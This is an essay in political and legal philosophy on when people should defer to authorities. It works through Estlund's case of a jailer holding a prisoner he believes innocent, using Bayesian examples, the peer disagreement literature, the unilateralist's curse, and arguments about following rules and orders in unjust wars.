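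Grundmann denies that a claim is more likely to be wrong just because it sounds outrageous. If someone added 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator and lifted it evenly all the way round, it would be about 1.9 metres off the ground, because adding 12 metres to the circumference of any circle adds 12 ÷ 2π metres to its radius. Most people guess that the gap would be almost nothing. Someone who rejected every expert claim that seemed absurd would also reject this correct answer.

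The rope example shows that a strong feeling of absurdity can mislead, but the parishioner also has her experience of the many men and women she has met. Grundmann could let her ask whether other moral authorities agree with the pastor, or whether he is an expert at all. But if everyone she regards as an authority agrees with him, these questions won't help her much, and the total evidence view better explains why she should still reject the claim. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises another problem for pre-emption, about experts who prey on the people who trust them.

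For Jason, the two views often agree. Suppose a court convicts a man of a burglary, but a prison log lists him as locked in a cell that night. If the court never saw the log, both views let Jason count it as evidence. The views differ if the jurors saw the log and convicted him anyway. Grundmann would have Jason assume that the verdict already accounts for the log, perhaps because a witness showed it was forged. Lackey would let Jason weigh the log himself, though he should also consider why it didn't persuade the jurors.

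### Evidence that the court never had

An example with invented figures shows how far one piece of unshared evidence can shift a reasonable person's belief. Suppose a guilty verdict from a fair court is right 95 percent of the time, so the odds of guilt are 19 to 1. After the trial, Jason receives a letter from a man who confesses to the crime and describes how he did it. Suppose such letters appear in 1 in 20 cases when the convicted person is innocent and 1 in 1,000 when he is guilty, since cranks and loyal friends sometimes write them too. The letter is then 50 times as likely if the convicted person is innocent as if he is guilty.

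Out of 20,000 convicted prisoners, 19,000 are guilty and 1,000 are innocent. Letters turn up for 19 of the guilty prisoners and 50 of the innocent ones. Jason's prisoner is one of these 69, so the probability that he is guilty is 19 in 69, or about 28 percent.

This is Bayes' rule, which says that the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, meaning how much likelier the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other:

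19/1 × 1/50 = 19/50

Jason can therefore respect the court's record and still conclude that the man is probably innocent. He started from the jurors' verdict and added something they didn't have, so he isn't claiming to be a better judge of evidence than they are.

The result depends heavily on the likelihood ratio. To make innocence more likely than guilt, the letter has to be more than 19 times as likely if the man is innocent as if he is guilty. If false confessions turned up for 1 in 200 guilty prisoners instead of 1 in 1,000, the letter would be only ten times as likely, and the probability of guilt would be about 66 percent. To estimate the ratio, Jason would have to know something about how common such letters are, and most jailers don't. The letter must also be independent of what the court heard. If its author took all his details from the defence lawyer's speech, Jason has learned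 nothing new and can't multiply the odds.

Now suppose the letter arrived before the trial, and the jurors read it and convicted the man anyway. If they gave it proper weight, the other evidence must have been strong enough to convince them despite it. The verdict then already reflects the letter, so Jason would be counting it twice if he used it to lower the odds again. If verdicts reached this way are also right 95 percent of the time, he should stay at 95 percent.

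He may suspect that the jurors simply ignored the letter. In that case, the verdict reflects only the other evidence, and he can use the letter as if they had never seen it. His overall estimate should be an average of 95 percent and 28 percent, weighted by how likely he thinks each explanation is once he has taken the conviction into account:

| Probability that the jurors ignored the letter | Probability that the man is guilty |
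|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 67% | 50% |
| 100% | 28% |

So Jason has to be about two-thirds sure that the jurors ignored the letter before he should think the man more likely innocent than guilty. The figure in the top row may be too high, since juries that convict despite strong evidence of innocence could be wrong more often than juries in general. But even a letter this strong changes his estimate much less once the jury has read it.

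Estlund's original case belongs in the bottom row, but a real jailer has to estimate the figure in the left-hand column. He might learn it from a juror who admits that nobody read the letter. Without information like that, he merely disagrees with the jurors about what the evidence shows.

### Disagreement about the same evidence

Philosophers who study peer disagreement ask how people should respond to this kind of disagreement. Adam Elga counts two people as epistemic peers on a question if each thinks the other is as likely as they are to be mistaken about it. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen takes the conciliatory view that each should become much less confident and regard the two answers as about equally likely.

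The argument for conciliation is that neither friend can settle who made the mistake by pointing to the disputed calculation. The diner who got $43 can't reason that her friend must be wrong because the answer is $43. Elga adds that if she could favour her own answer in each such dispute, she could eventually conclude that she was the better calculator just by counting the disagreements in which she judged herself right, which would be absurd.

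Thomas Kelly defended a steadfast view, on which a person who has assessed the evidence correctly can be justified in keeping her belief when a peer disagrees. If one friend reasoned well and the other badly, Kelly sees no reason for both to adopt an intermediate view. What they should believe depends on what the evidence supports, even if one of them misread it. In later work he gave more weight to peers' opinions and argued that people should consider them together with the original evidence. This is also called a total evidence view, but it concerns peers rather than experts, as Lackey's does. Zagzebski considers Kelly's later view a well-motivated middle position and says it is close to her own.

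An extreme restaurant case suggests that peers shouldn't always give each other's answers equal weight. In Grundmann's version, five friends have a bill of €242, and one of them says that everyone owes €450. Nobody should take this answer as seriously as €48. But conciliationists can explain why, because the others know without relying on the disputed calculation that one person's share can't be larger than the whole bill.

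Jason has no such check on the jury's verdict. The jurors were better placed than peers would be, since they were in the courtroom and discussed the evidence with one another, while he watched on television. On the conciliatory view, he should therefore move most of the way towards their verdict, unless he has separate evidence that something went wrong in the jury room. On Kelly's original view, he can keep his belief if he weighed the evidence correctly, as he did in Estlund's case.

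But a jailer who had misread the evidence would think that this applied to him too. Kelly can answer that people can misapply any rule about belief. For example, someone might conciliate with a fool he has mistaken for a peer. This is a fair answer to the question of who is justified, but it doesn't give Jason a way to tell whether he is the jailer who read the evidence correctly.

### Insight that a person can't put into words

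Jason might say that he saw something in the witness's manner that he can't describe, and that this is why the jurors missed it. Peter van Inwagen made a similar suggestion about philosophy. His paper *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?* examines what would follow if people consistently applied the principle in its title, which comes from W. K. Clifford. His own example is free will, which he thought was incompatible with determinism. David Lewis, whom he regarded as a formidable philosopher, disagreed, even though each knew the other's arguments. Van Inwagen was unwilling to call his own belief unjustified, so he suggested that he might have some insight that he couldn't communicate to Lewis.

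A blog post called *Reasonable Disagreement* reconstructs the defence as follows. Neither philosopher is irrational, and each has examined everything he knows to be relevant. Each one's evidence includes either an insight he can't communicate or an error he can't tell apart from one, and nothing they can say to each other has shown either of them which he has. They can therefore reasonably disagree.

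But Lewis could make the same argument. If he also felt that he saw something van Inwagen had missed, at least one of them had the feeling without the insight. The feeling would be evidence for van Inwagen's view only if people who are right have it more often than people who are wrong, and neither man had any way of showing that. The argument may excuse each of them for keeping his belief, but it gives neither a reason to think the other is mistaken. The jurors could likewise say they disbelieved the witness because of something they saw in her manner.

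Some people know things they can't explain. A jailer with thirty years of experience might be able to tell when prisoners are lying but not say how. If he had written down his hunches over the years, others could check them against later court rulings. If courts had cleared most of the prisoners he believed and few of the others, his next hunch would be some evidence even though he couldn't explain it. Such a record would be hard to build because courts reopen few cases, and for most philosophical questions nobody knows how to build one.

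### Moral disagreement and moral deference

In the embezzlement case, Jason disagrees with the court about punishment. Even if he and the judge agreed on every fact about the theft, he would still think a sentence of more than five years was indefensible. This is a moral judgment, and many people think moral judgments are the one kind a person should make for himself.

Nguyen (2011), in *An Ethics of Uncertainty*, distinguishes two versions of the idea that people should rely on their own moral judgment. The stricter version holds that other people's moral opinions shouldn't influence anyone at all. The more moderate version holds that disagreement is a reason to think again, but that a person may then rely entirely on his own conclusion. Nguyen rejects both, arguing that people check their memories and calculations against those of others because they know they make mistakes, and that they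 make mistakes about morality too. If someone reconsiders and a thoughtful and decent person still disagrees with him, he has some reason to doubt himself, even if he can't find anything wrong with his reasoning. Nguyen considers this self-doubt a way of taking moral questions seriously, and quite different from obedience.

Elga's work suggests a way to resist. People who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related questions, so neither side has to regard the other as equally reliable on the subject. Jason and a judge who routinely hands down twenty-year sentences for small thefts might be in the same position. This reply is dangerous because it can let a person dismiss anyone whose moral outlook differs enough from his own.

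Even someone who accepts that disagreement matters may object to full moral deference, which is adopting a moral belief just because someone else holds it. Sarah McGrath has tried to explain what is troubling about it. It seems fine to believe that a bridge is unsafe because an engineer said so, but odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so, if the person already knows all the relevant facts about animals and farming. McGrath treats this as a puzzle for people who think there are moral facts. If there are, some people presumably know more of them than others, and it isn't clear why deferring to those people should seem odd.

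One possible explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but Lackey reports that McGrath argues there is no such independent check for moral expertise. McGrath has also argued that a controversial moral belief isn't knowledge if the believer has no more reason to think his opponents are mistaken than to think he is. But this wouldn't give Jason a reason to accept the sentence, because if he and the judge are equally likely to be wrong, the judge doesn't know that the sentence is just either.

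Alison Hills gives a different explanation. She describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but comes to believe, on a reliable friend's word, that eating it is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know this, but Eleanor doesn't understand why it is wrong. Someone with moral understanding can give the reasons for a conclusion and work out what follows in similar cases. Hills also thinks that fully admirable actions come from such understanding. Zagzebski agrees that testimony can't supply moral understanding, though she thinks it can justify a moral belief. If Jason believed only on the judge's word that twenty years was fair, he couldn't explain the sentence to the prisoner or work out what the next embezzler deserved.

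David Enoch defends moral deference despite these costs. His example is a citizen who tends to support his government's wars when they start and regret it later. The citizen's friend is usually right about them from the start. When the next war comes and the two disagree, Enoch thinks the citizen should defer, because doing so lowers the risk of supporting an unjust war. If he insists on working it out for himself, he puts other people's lives at risk for the sake of his own moral understanding.

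This argument is strong when the person deferring has good evidence that someone else is more reliable, and it answers Hills in cases where a mistake would harm other people. Lackey describes a similar case, in which a person who knows she is bad at recognising sexism relies on a colleague who is good at it. If she weighed the colleague's opinion against her own, she could bring back the bias she was trying to avoid. Lackey quotes Paulina Sliwa's point that moral advice can stop people from rationalising their way to the answer they wanted.

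But Enoch's argument supports deferring to whoever is more reliable, and this needn't be the authority. A judge may know more than Jason about how sentences work, what other embezzlers receive and which punishments deter people. Those are good reasons to listen to her, but they don't show that she is better at judging how much of a man's life $1,000 is worth. If Jason's sister had a better record on such questions, the argument from risk would imply that he should defer to his sister.

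### From believing to acting

Arnon Keren distinguishes deciding what to believe from deciding what to do. As Zagzebski describes his argument, someone deciding whether to sell a stock can sell it or keep it, but someone considering a claim can believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgment. Keren concludes that a person who disagrees with an expert may sometimes do best to suspend judgment. Zagzebski replies that the expert can also recommend suspending judgment, in which case following the expert would still be the better policy.

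If Jason the television viewer thinks that the man is 61 percent likely to be guilty, he can take Keren's advice, say that he doesn't know, and leave it there. Jason the jailer can be just as unsure, but he still has to either lock the cell tonight or leave it unlocked. Nguyen thinks that self-doubt should lead to restraint in action, but it isn't obvious what restraint would be here, because leaving things as they are means keeping a man in prison.

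A justified belief that an order is wrong does not by itself give someone permission to act on that belief. A spectator who watches the replay may know that the referee was mistaken, but she has no right to change the score. Jason can reasonably believe, based on the confession letter, that the man is probably innocent. He would need a further argument to show that the court's order doesn't bind him when it is mistaken, and another to show that a 72 percent chance of innocence is enough for a jailer to act on.

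Jason could also have grounds for objecting to the imprisonment without believing that the man is innocent. At a 61 percent probability of guilt, he should think the man more likely guilty than innocent, yet no decent court would knowingly convict anyone on those odds. He could instead send the letter to the court. If the judges read it carefully and upheld the conviction, Jason would have to raise his estimate of the man's guilt, because he would no longer be the only one who had seen the letter.

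## Deference as a general policy

Jason may not be the only person who could let the prisoner out. Suppose the prison has twenty guards who have all read about the trial, and each could leave a gate unlocked during his shift. If the prisoner is guilty, each guard has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to free him. Any one guard might think this a tolerable risk. But the prisoner gets out if even one guard makes that mistake, and if their errors are independent, the chance of this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

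*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people can each do something without the others' agreement, and each relies on his own estimate of whether it would be good for everyone. Whoever has the highest estimate effectively decides for the group, and that estimate is likely to be too high. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a grazier, thought that a few would do little harm and released them, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

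### How the curse works

Let V be the true value of an action, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N agents estimates V with a random error, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. An agent wrongly judges a harmful action to be worthwhile if his error is larger than −V, which has probability

p = 1 − F(−V)

The probability that at least one of the N agents makes this mistake is

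P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, a single agent makes the mistake about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes it is about 50 percent with four agents and 58 percent with five, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem. The average of many independent estimates tends to get closer to the truth as the group grows, while the highest estimate tends to get further away. So the twenty guards could be very good judges as a group and very dangerous as individuals. Suppose a prison holds 1,000 convicted prisoners, of whom 50 are innocent. Each guard recognises 80 percent of the innocent ones but also believes that 5 percent of the guilty ones are innocent. With independent errors, the results would be roughly as follows:

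| Who decides on releases | Innocent prisoners released | Guilty prisoners released |
|---|---|---|
| One designated guard | 40 | 48 |
| Any guard who wants to | 50 | 609 |
| A majority of the guards | 50 | 0 |

Real guards read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so their errors would overlap. If all twenty always made the same mistakes, the result would be the same whether one guard decided, any guard could act alone, or all of them voted.

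The curse also requires that several people can do the same thing. If twenty jailers each guard a different prisoner, one of them will probably make a mistake eventually, but each guilty prisoner still has only a 5 percent chance of getting out. The curse is not specific to disobedience, either. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it applies equally when any member of a group can block something, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can with their vetoes. If a pardon needed the signatures of five officials, the most pessimistic official would decide, and too many innocent people would stay in prison.

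### What the guards should do about it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. People in this situation should become less willing to act alone, to the point where the group no longer acts too often. (Where anyone can block an action, they should become less willing to block it.)

The guards could talk and share what they know, and the one who wants to open the gate might learn why the others don't. But sometimes there isn't time to talk, or people don't know who else could act, and people can still disagree after hearing everything.

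Jason can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. If another guard is going to open the gate anyway, Jason's choice makes no difference. It matters only if the other nineteen would keep the gate locked, so he should assume they would and ask whether he still thinks the man should go free. Sensible bidders at an auction do something similar. They know the winner has usually overestimated the item, so they offer less than they think it is worth.

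In one version of the model, the value of the action is as likely to be positive as negative. A lone agent should then act on any estimate above zero. Measured in standard deviations of the agents' errors, two agents should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four agents should each wait for an estimate above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do such calculations, but anyone can use the general idea that an agent should be more careful the more people could have acted and didn't.

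Bostrom and colleagues' third approach is to "comply in action, defy in thought". Jason can still believe the man is innocent but leave the decision to someone else. Even letting the tallest guard decide would remove the bias, because only one estimate would count. They suggest more sensible rules, such as a majority vote, or deferring to existing laws and institutions where these would prevent the problem.

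The last suggestion supports having some procedure that stops twenty people from each being able to release anyone. Obeying the court would serve this purpose, and courts already exist, but letting the tallest guard decide would work nearly as well in the model. The argument therefore gives the court no special right to decide. Bostrom and colleagues also admit that deferring to existing institutions sometimes means deferring to biased ones.

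### When the curse matters less

If the other guards could undo a mistaken release, they would have less to fear from it. Bostrom and colleagues say the problem remains in a milder form, since undoing mistakes takes effort and some harm may happen first. Jason's prisoner might be recaptured, but perhaps only after stealing from someone else. Keeping him locked up isn't fully reversible either, because if he is innocent, he can't get back the years he has lost.

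The reason the other guards haven't acted also matters. If a confession letter came only to Jason, the others left the gate locked without knowing about it, so he can't judge from their inaction how convincing the letter is. In the model's terms, he is then close to being a single agent. But he would need to be fairly sure that only he received a letter, because a crank who writes to one guard may well have written to the others, who threw his letters away.

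The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* warns against assuming that the unilateralist's curse affects every agent. People who already allow for it in their estimates shouldn't correct for it again. The same applies to people who are already deterred by something else. For example, a guard who would lose his job for freeing a prisoner probably won't do it if he estimates that the benefit is only slight.

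History seems to provide a harder objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues accept that much of what people now regard as progress began with such acts of defiance, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the vote could include members of the public. They also suggest that people in the past may have been so deferential for other reasons that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of defiance.

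The second reply is the most useful. People with security clearances probably had similar careers and loyalties, so agreement among a hundred of them was much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who had formed their opinions independently. Jason should be equally wary of a poll of prison guards if he thinks guards tend to assume that every prisoner is guilty.

### The gap between making rules and following them

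The officials who run prisons have to give jailers a general rule. Suppose they consider letting jailers release any prisoner they know to be innocent, and expect 40 jailers to use this exception, 10 correctly and 30 by mistake. They should order every jailer to hold every convicted prisoner unless they think that keeping an innocent man in prison is more than three times as bad as releasing a guilty one. But 10 innocent prisoners will then stay in prison, and a jailer who could free one of them may have good reason to break the rule.

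Alexander (1991) argues in *The Gap* that in any plausible legal system, what a person has most reason to do can differ from what the best rule requires, even after he has counted the value of having rules and the harm that breaking one might do. This is because people make mistakes when they try to do the right thing case by case. They may do better by following simple rules, although simple rules are sometimes wrong. An official can therefore be right to punish someone who had a good reason to break a good rule.

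Frederick Schauer, another legal philosopher, called the same thing the asymmetry of authority. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer 1991) supposes for the sake of argument that a subject should always do what she thinks best, all things considered. The authority should then also do what it thinks best, and if it expects her to make many mistakes, that may mean stopping her from using her own judgment. *The Rules of Jurisprudence*, Schauer's 1991 reply to his critics, gives the example of conscientious police officers who tend to undervalue suspects' rights. Their supervisors have good moral reasons to make them follow the rules, even if each officer would be wrong to give up thinking for himself.

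The authority can't solve this by adding "unless there are better reasons to disobey". As Alexander says, such a rule would be almost worthless as a rule, because people would still have to work out the right answer for themselves. Schauer suggests giving rules a fixed extra weight, so that people break them only for especially strong reasons. Alexander replies that someone whose reasons for disobeying are stronger, but not by enough to overcome the extra weight, should still disobey on the balance of reasons and obey according to the rule. Schauer accepts this and says he never meant to close the gap.

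Alexander also considers punishing people severely for breaking a rule, but only when breaking it turns out to have been a mistake. A jailer would then need to be very sure before opening a gate. Alexander thinks this could still allow too many mistaken violations, and that officials would find it hard to punish people who had acted in good faith. *Between Legality and Anarchy* (Almeida Ribeiro, 2018) argues that the gap is real but manageable.

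Alexander and Schauer applied the idea to courts in joint articles that Alexander (2026) describes in *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One*. They argued that other officials should follow the US Supreme Court's interpretations of the Constitution, even mistaken ones, because settling a dispute imperfectly is usually better than leaving it unsettled. But they allowed for exceptions, such as Abraham Lincoln's rejection of *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to Black people and protected slavery. They saw no inconsistency in saying that the Court was right to demand Lincoln's obedience and that he was right to refuse it.

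If they are right, the prison officials can have good reason to order Jason to hold the man, and even to punish him if he doesn't, without Jason having a duty to obey. In Estlund's terms, the officials would have legitimacy without authority. The chapter *Exclusionary Rules* (2018) observes that this gap also casts doubt on exclusionary reasons. But Raz can question the assumption that Schauer makes for the sake of argument. If a directive excludes some of Jason's reasons, he shouldn't act on his own view of the balance of all his reasons.

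The gap is also narrower than it looks. If all Jason knows is that he is one of 40 jailers who feel certain, he has a one in four chance of being right, and the officials' reason for refusing the exception is also a good reason for him to obey. The gap appears when a jailer has evidence that the officials can't safely act on. Suppose he spent the night of the burglary playing cards with the prisoner, fifty miles away. He knows his story is true, but the officials can't tell him apart from a jailer who tells the same story because he took a bribe, so they have to give both the same order.

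### Following the best policy when it is wrong

One might still tell the honest jailer to follow whatever policy is best for jailers, even when it gives the wrong result. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart rejects this kind of reasoning in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), where he attacks the view that an act is right if it follows a rule with good consequences overall. He imagines a rule that produces the best results in 99 percent of cases, and a person who knows that this case is an exception. If breaking the rule would prevent avoidable misery, Smart thinks it is superstitious to follow it anyway, and he calls doing so "rule-worship".

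Smart compares the rule to a nautical almanac that gives sailors their correct position 99 percent of the time. A sailor in a hurry should use the almanac. But Smart thinks a sailor who has time to calculate his position directly, and is sure of his calculation, would be foolish to prefer the almanac.

Smart makes an important exception for a sailor who is likely enough to make a mistake in his calculations. Suppose the sailor makes a mistake in 5 percent of them. When he disagrees with the almanac, he is right only about 16 percent of the time, because his mistakes are much more common than the almanac's, as in the problem of the 100 choices. Now suppose that a second sailor, who is equally reliable and whose errors are independent of the first's, gets the same answer. The chance that they are right rises to at least 78 percent, and it is higher if two people who make mistakes usually get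 different wrong answers.

Schauer defends rules on similar grounds. He asks whether it is immoral to prefer a procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand to one that produces ten. A person who knows she tends to underestimate her own errors might reasonably decide in advance not to reconsider a rule in particular cases. She might even resolve to give the rule the same weight when nobody would find out she had broken it. This is relevant to Jason, who could secretly let the man escape and might too easily persuade himself that it would affect no one else.

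But Schauer's argument is about people who may be mistaken, while Smart's example is about someone who knows that he isn't. Asking what would happen if every jailer did the same doesn't help, because the answer depends on what counts as the same. Many guilty people would go free if every jailer released the prisoners he *believed* to be innocent, but none would if every jailer released only those he *knew* to be innocent. A jailer can't always tell whether he knows a prisoner is innocent or only believes it.

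A better policy would therefore require jailers to check their beliefs before acting on them. Jason could show the evidence to a lawyer without telling her what he thinks, or ask a colleague to look for an innocent explanation of whatever troubles him about the verdict. Their agreement would be stronger evidence that he is right if they hadn't learned about the case from him.

Simon (2012) describes a real prosecutor who faced a similar choice. Daniel Bibb had spent two years investigating a case in Manhattan and thought the defendants were innocent. When his office assigned him to present the case against them, he "threw" it. The legal ethicist David Luban praised him, but Bradley Wendel objected that Luban had ignored the institution Bibb worked for, in which his superiors were responsible for deciding. After two years of work, Bibb knew far more about his case than a guard who has read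 about a trial in the newspaper. If his superiors had studied the same evidence, their disagreement should have lowered his confidence, by an amount that depended on how carefully they had looked at it.

Checking could also confirm that the verdict was wrong. A sailor who can see the lighthouse shouldn't steer onto the rocks just because his almanac is usually right. Similarly, if Jason knows that the man is innocent, the court's good record no longer gives him any reason to think otherwise. He might still worry about encouraging other guards to open gates, or about weakening respect for verdicts, but he has to weigh those concerns against the years the man would spend in prison. To show that Jason must hold him anyway, a defender of the court needs an argument that doesn't depend on the chance that Jason is mistaken.

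## Estlund's argument that honest mistakes can bind

In his 2007 article, Estlund tries to give such an argument. He grants that the jury was wrong and that Jason knows it, but still thinks Jason has a duty to keep the cell locked. Starting from the jailer's case, he wants to show that soldiers can have a duty to fight in an unjust war, even when they believe it is unjust.

Estlund thinks Michael Walzer's view clears too many such soldiers and Francisco de Vitoria's clears too few. Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), holds that soldiers aren't to blame for an unjust war as long as they obey the rules about how to fight it. Vitoria, a theologian writing in 1539, held that soldiers must refuse to fight if the war seems plainly unjust to them, because nobody may kill an innocent person on anyone's authority. Estlund counts enemy soldiers as innocent in this sense when the war against them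 is unjust, since killing them wrongs them.

The main steps of his argument are these:

1. If a fair and competent court has sentenced a man to twenty years, his jailer may hold him for all twenty, even if the jailer knows that anything over five is indefensible.
2. After five years the man deserves no further punishment, so the jailer is knowingly imprisoning an innocent person.
3. So it isn't always wrong to do serious harm knowingly to an innocent person.
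4. What permits the jailer to do it, and also gives him a duty to, is that the order came from a procedure that honestly tries, and tends, to punish only the guilty.
5. The same kind of procedure can give an executioner a duty to kill a person she knows to be innocent, provided that death would be a just punishment for the crime.
6. A country can decide whether to go to war by a procedure that tries, and tends, to approve only just wars.
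7. So a soldier can have a duty to fight in an unjust war if such a procedure approved it by mistake.

Estlund's conclusion covers only orders that would bind the soldier if the war were just. It also excludes some honest mistakes, because an order must stay within what he calls a range of error.

### The jailer

Estlund expects most people to agree with him about the innocent prisoner, but for anyone who doesn't, he offers the case of a prisoner whose sentence is too long. Most prisons probably have jailers who think some sentences are too long. Few people would want those jailers to act on their own judgment and release prisoners they think have served enough time. Yet a prisoner who has served all the time he deserves seems to have as good a claim to go free as an innocent one.

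Estlund argues against a view he calls *the primacy of private judgment*. On this view, a jailer has neither a duty nor a permission to keep an innocent person in jail, and should follow his own judgment and set the person free. If Jason may keep the embezzler in jail in the sixth year, this view is false.

A critic might reply that even in the sixth year, the embezzler differs from an innocent man. By stealing, he exposed himself to punishment, and perhaps also to the risk that a court would misjudge how much he deserved. The innocent man did nothing to take on that risk. Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, mentions the idea that a duty to obey the law might include a duty to accept the decisions of legitimate institutions, even mistaken ones. That would answer the critic, because the convicted man would then have this duty as much as his jailer does. But the idea doesn't help with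 soldiers, whose victims usually owe no obedience to the government that sent them.

To refute the primacy of private judgment, Estlund only needs to show that Jason *may* hold the man. Jason might also be free to release him, just as a person may risk his life to save a stranger but may also decline to. Estlund needs a further reason to think that Jason *must* hold him. One reason he gives starts from the view that Jason could resign on the spot but shouldn't free the prisoner. People who hold this view find resigning acceptable because another jailer will take over, which assumes that the court's decision ought to stand.

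In his 2025 article, Estlund adds the common thought that a jailer who freed a convict would be making himself judge and jury. He admits that other people find it just as implausible that an order could permit anyone to jail the innocent. He thinks neither side has an argument that should move the other, because they start from different intuitions. This defence is modest, so the first premise will persuade only readers who already find it plausible.

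### The executioner and the soldier

In Estlund's second example, Elizabeth is an executioner for the state of Texas. The defendant's trial was fair and the jury was honest, but the jurors ignored very strong evidence that he was innocent. The prosecutor, who believed his own case, had misled them. Elizabeth can see that the defendant is innocent. She could rig the switch to fail, and he might then escape. Estlund stipulates that the official view of the defendant's guilt will never change, so a delay would not clear his name.

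Estlund argues that Elizabeth can have a duty to throw the switch, mainly by comparing her case with Jason's. Twenty years in prison is already a very severe harm, and he doesn't see why a more severe one should shift the decision from the court to the person who carries out the sentence.

The soldier's case needs a different procedure, because no jury decides whether a war is just. Estlund thinks that public debate and elections can serve the jury's role in certain kinds of democracy, though not in every country with free elections. He says that declarations of war have often lacked the authority to bind soldiers.

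### The honest mistake standard

To find out what gives a verdict its authority, Estlund imagines replacing the trial with a vote. Citizens vote on whether to imprison a defendant, but they don't consider whether he is guilty. One wants to get rid of a business competitor, and another wants to protect a friend. Everyone has one vote, including the defendant. The procedure is about as fair as it could be, but the result has no tendency to match the truth about the crime.

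Estlund thinks Jason would have no justification for holding a man whom this vote sent to prison, even if Jason believed the man was guilty. Normally, a jailer can say that the courts have looked into his prisoners' guilt and that his job is to carry out the sentence. Jason can't say this after the vote, because nobody has looked into whether the man is guilty. So a fair procedure isn't enough. Estlund instead proposes the honest mistake standard, which requires a procedure that tries to get the right answer and tends to get it.

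For a court's honest mistakes to bind, it must tend to reach correct verdicts as well as try to. If a court sincerely tested guilt by throwing defendants into a pond, its mistakes would be honest, but no jailer would have a duty to act on them. Estlund also requires the procedure to be legally legitimate, because accuracy alone isn't enough. A team of journalists who reinvestigated old cases might be right more often than juries are, but Jason has no duty to lock up the people they think guilty. The voting example supports the claim that a court's mistakes bind only if it seeks the truth, but it doesn't show that the court's right to command comes from seeking the truth.

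### Whether anyone is looking after justice

On Estlund's account, Jason doesn't have to agree with a verdict before carrying it out, but he does have to judge for himself whether the courts are duly looking after the question of guilt. He can't rely on the court's own assurance, because a corrupt court would vouch for itself too.

Sanson, the executioner of Paris, kept his post as regimes changed. People reviled him for it, and he answered that the government decided who should die and he only did his job. Estlund thinks this can be a good answer, but not from Sanson, because many of the people he executed had been condemned for plainly political reasons. The Nazi officials at Nuremberg pleaded that they were following orders, and their defense fails for the same kind of reason, since they had no decent reason to think that anyone in Hitler's government was looking after justice.

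Estlund disagrees here with Walzer, who reluctantly clears Erwin Rommel, a general who fought for Hitler but apparently kept to the rules of war. Walzer appeals to both the pressure on soldiers and the value of serving one's country. Estlund replies that soldiers face similar pressure over how they fight, yet Walzer holds them responsible for that. He thinks at least some German soldiers were to blame for never asking whether justice was being looked after. He is less sure how much to blame the lower ranks, who would have found this harder to judge and were more likely to have no acceptable alternative.

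For soldiers, the warning signs include severe limits on public debate, official deception or corruption, a public that can't learn the relevant facts, and a political system dominated by people eager for war. Estlund says most countries have some of these faults, and he has no formula for how many are too many. He adds that citizens who argue and protest about a proposed war help the soldiers, because open dissent makes it more likely that any mistake will be an honest one.

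Lefkowitz (2010), in *Legitimate Authority, Following Orders, and Wars of Questionable Justice*, argues that Estlund's theory also allows individuals to assess the justice of the wars they fight. The theory probably has to allow this, because a soldier who never thought about the reasons for a war couldn't tell an honest mistake from a pretext. For example, if a government says that its neighbour is about to attack, but its own published evidence shows no sign of this, a soldier who notices has reason to doubt both the justice of the war and the government's honesty.

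But soldiers who think a war is unjust will often think the debate about it was dishonest too. If they may disobey whenever they think the debate was dishonest, the duty to obey will bind very few of those who oppose the war. Estlund could ask them to name a fault they would recognise even if they supported the war, such as a closed newspaper or a forged report.

Lefkowitz also takes Estlund's view to be that combatants shouldn't be held responsible for the injustice of a war that their state believes is permissible. This summary is too generous to soldiers, because a government can sincerely believe a war is permissible after a careless debate, and its order then doesn't meet the honest mistake standard.

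### Why the duty doesn't depend on believing the verdict

Vitoria's strictness was not unusual in his tradition. Ryan (2011), in *Democratic Duty and the Moral Dilemmas of Soldiers*, explains that medieval writers compared soldiers on the unjust side to criminals. The idea that enemies fight as moral equals became explicit only in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, as the European system of states developed.

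Yet Vitoria also said that most citizens could rely on a public decision to go to war. As Estlund reads him, these two claims fit together because the decision is evidence that the war is just. Vitoria expected kings who decided alone to make mistakes, so he wanted war to depend on the opinion of many people and of the wise. After such consultation, a citizen's best evidence supports the war's being just. He may fight because he has good reason to believe he isn't killing innocent people.

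Estlund replies that no real government is reliable enough for this. An example with invented figures shows the problem. Suppose a well-informed soldier thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a proposed war is just. Her parliament approves 70 percent of the just wars put to it and 40 percent of the unjust ones. If it approves this war, she should raise her estimate to about 30 percent:

(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.14 ÷ 0.46

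The vote is evidence, but after taking it into account she should still think the war is probably unjust. Vitoria's view therefore implies that she should refuse.

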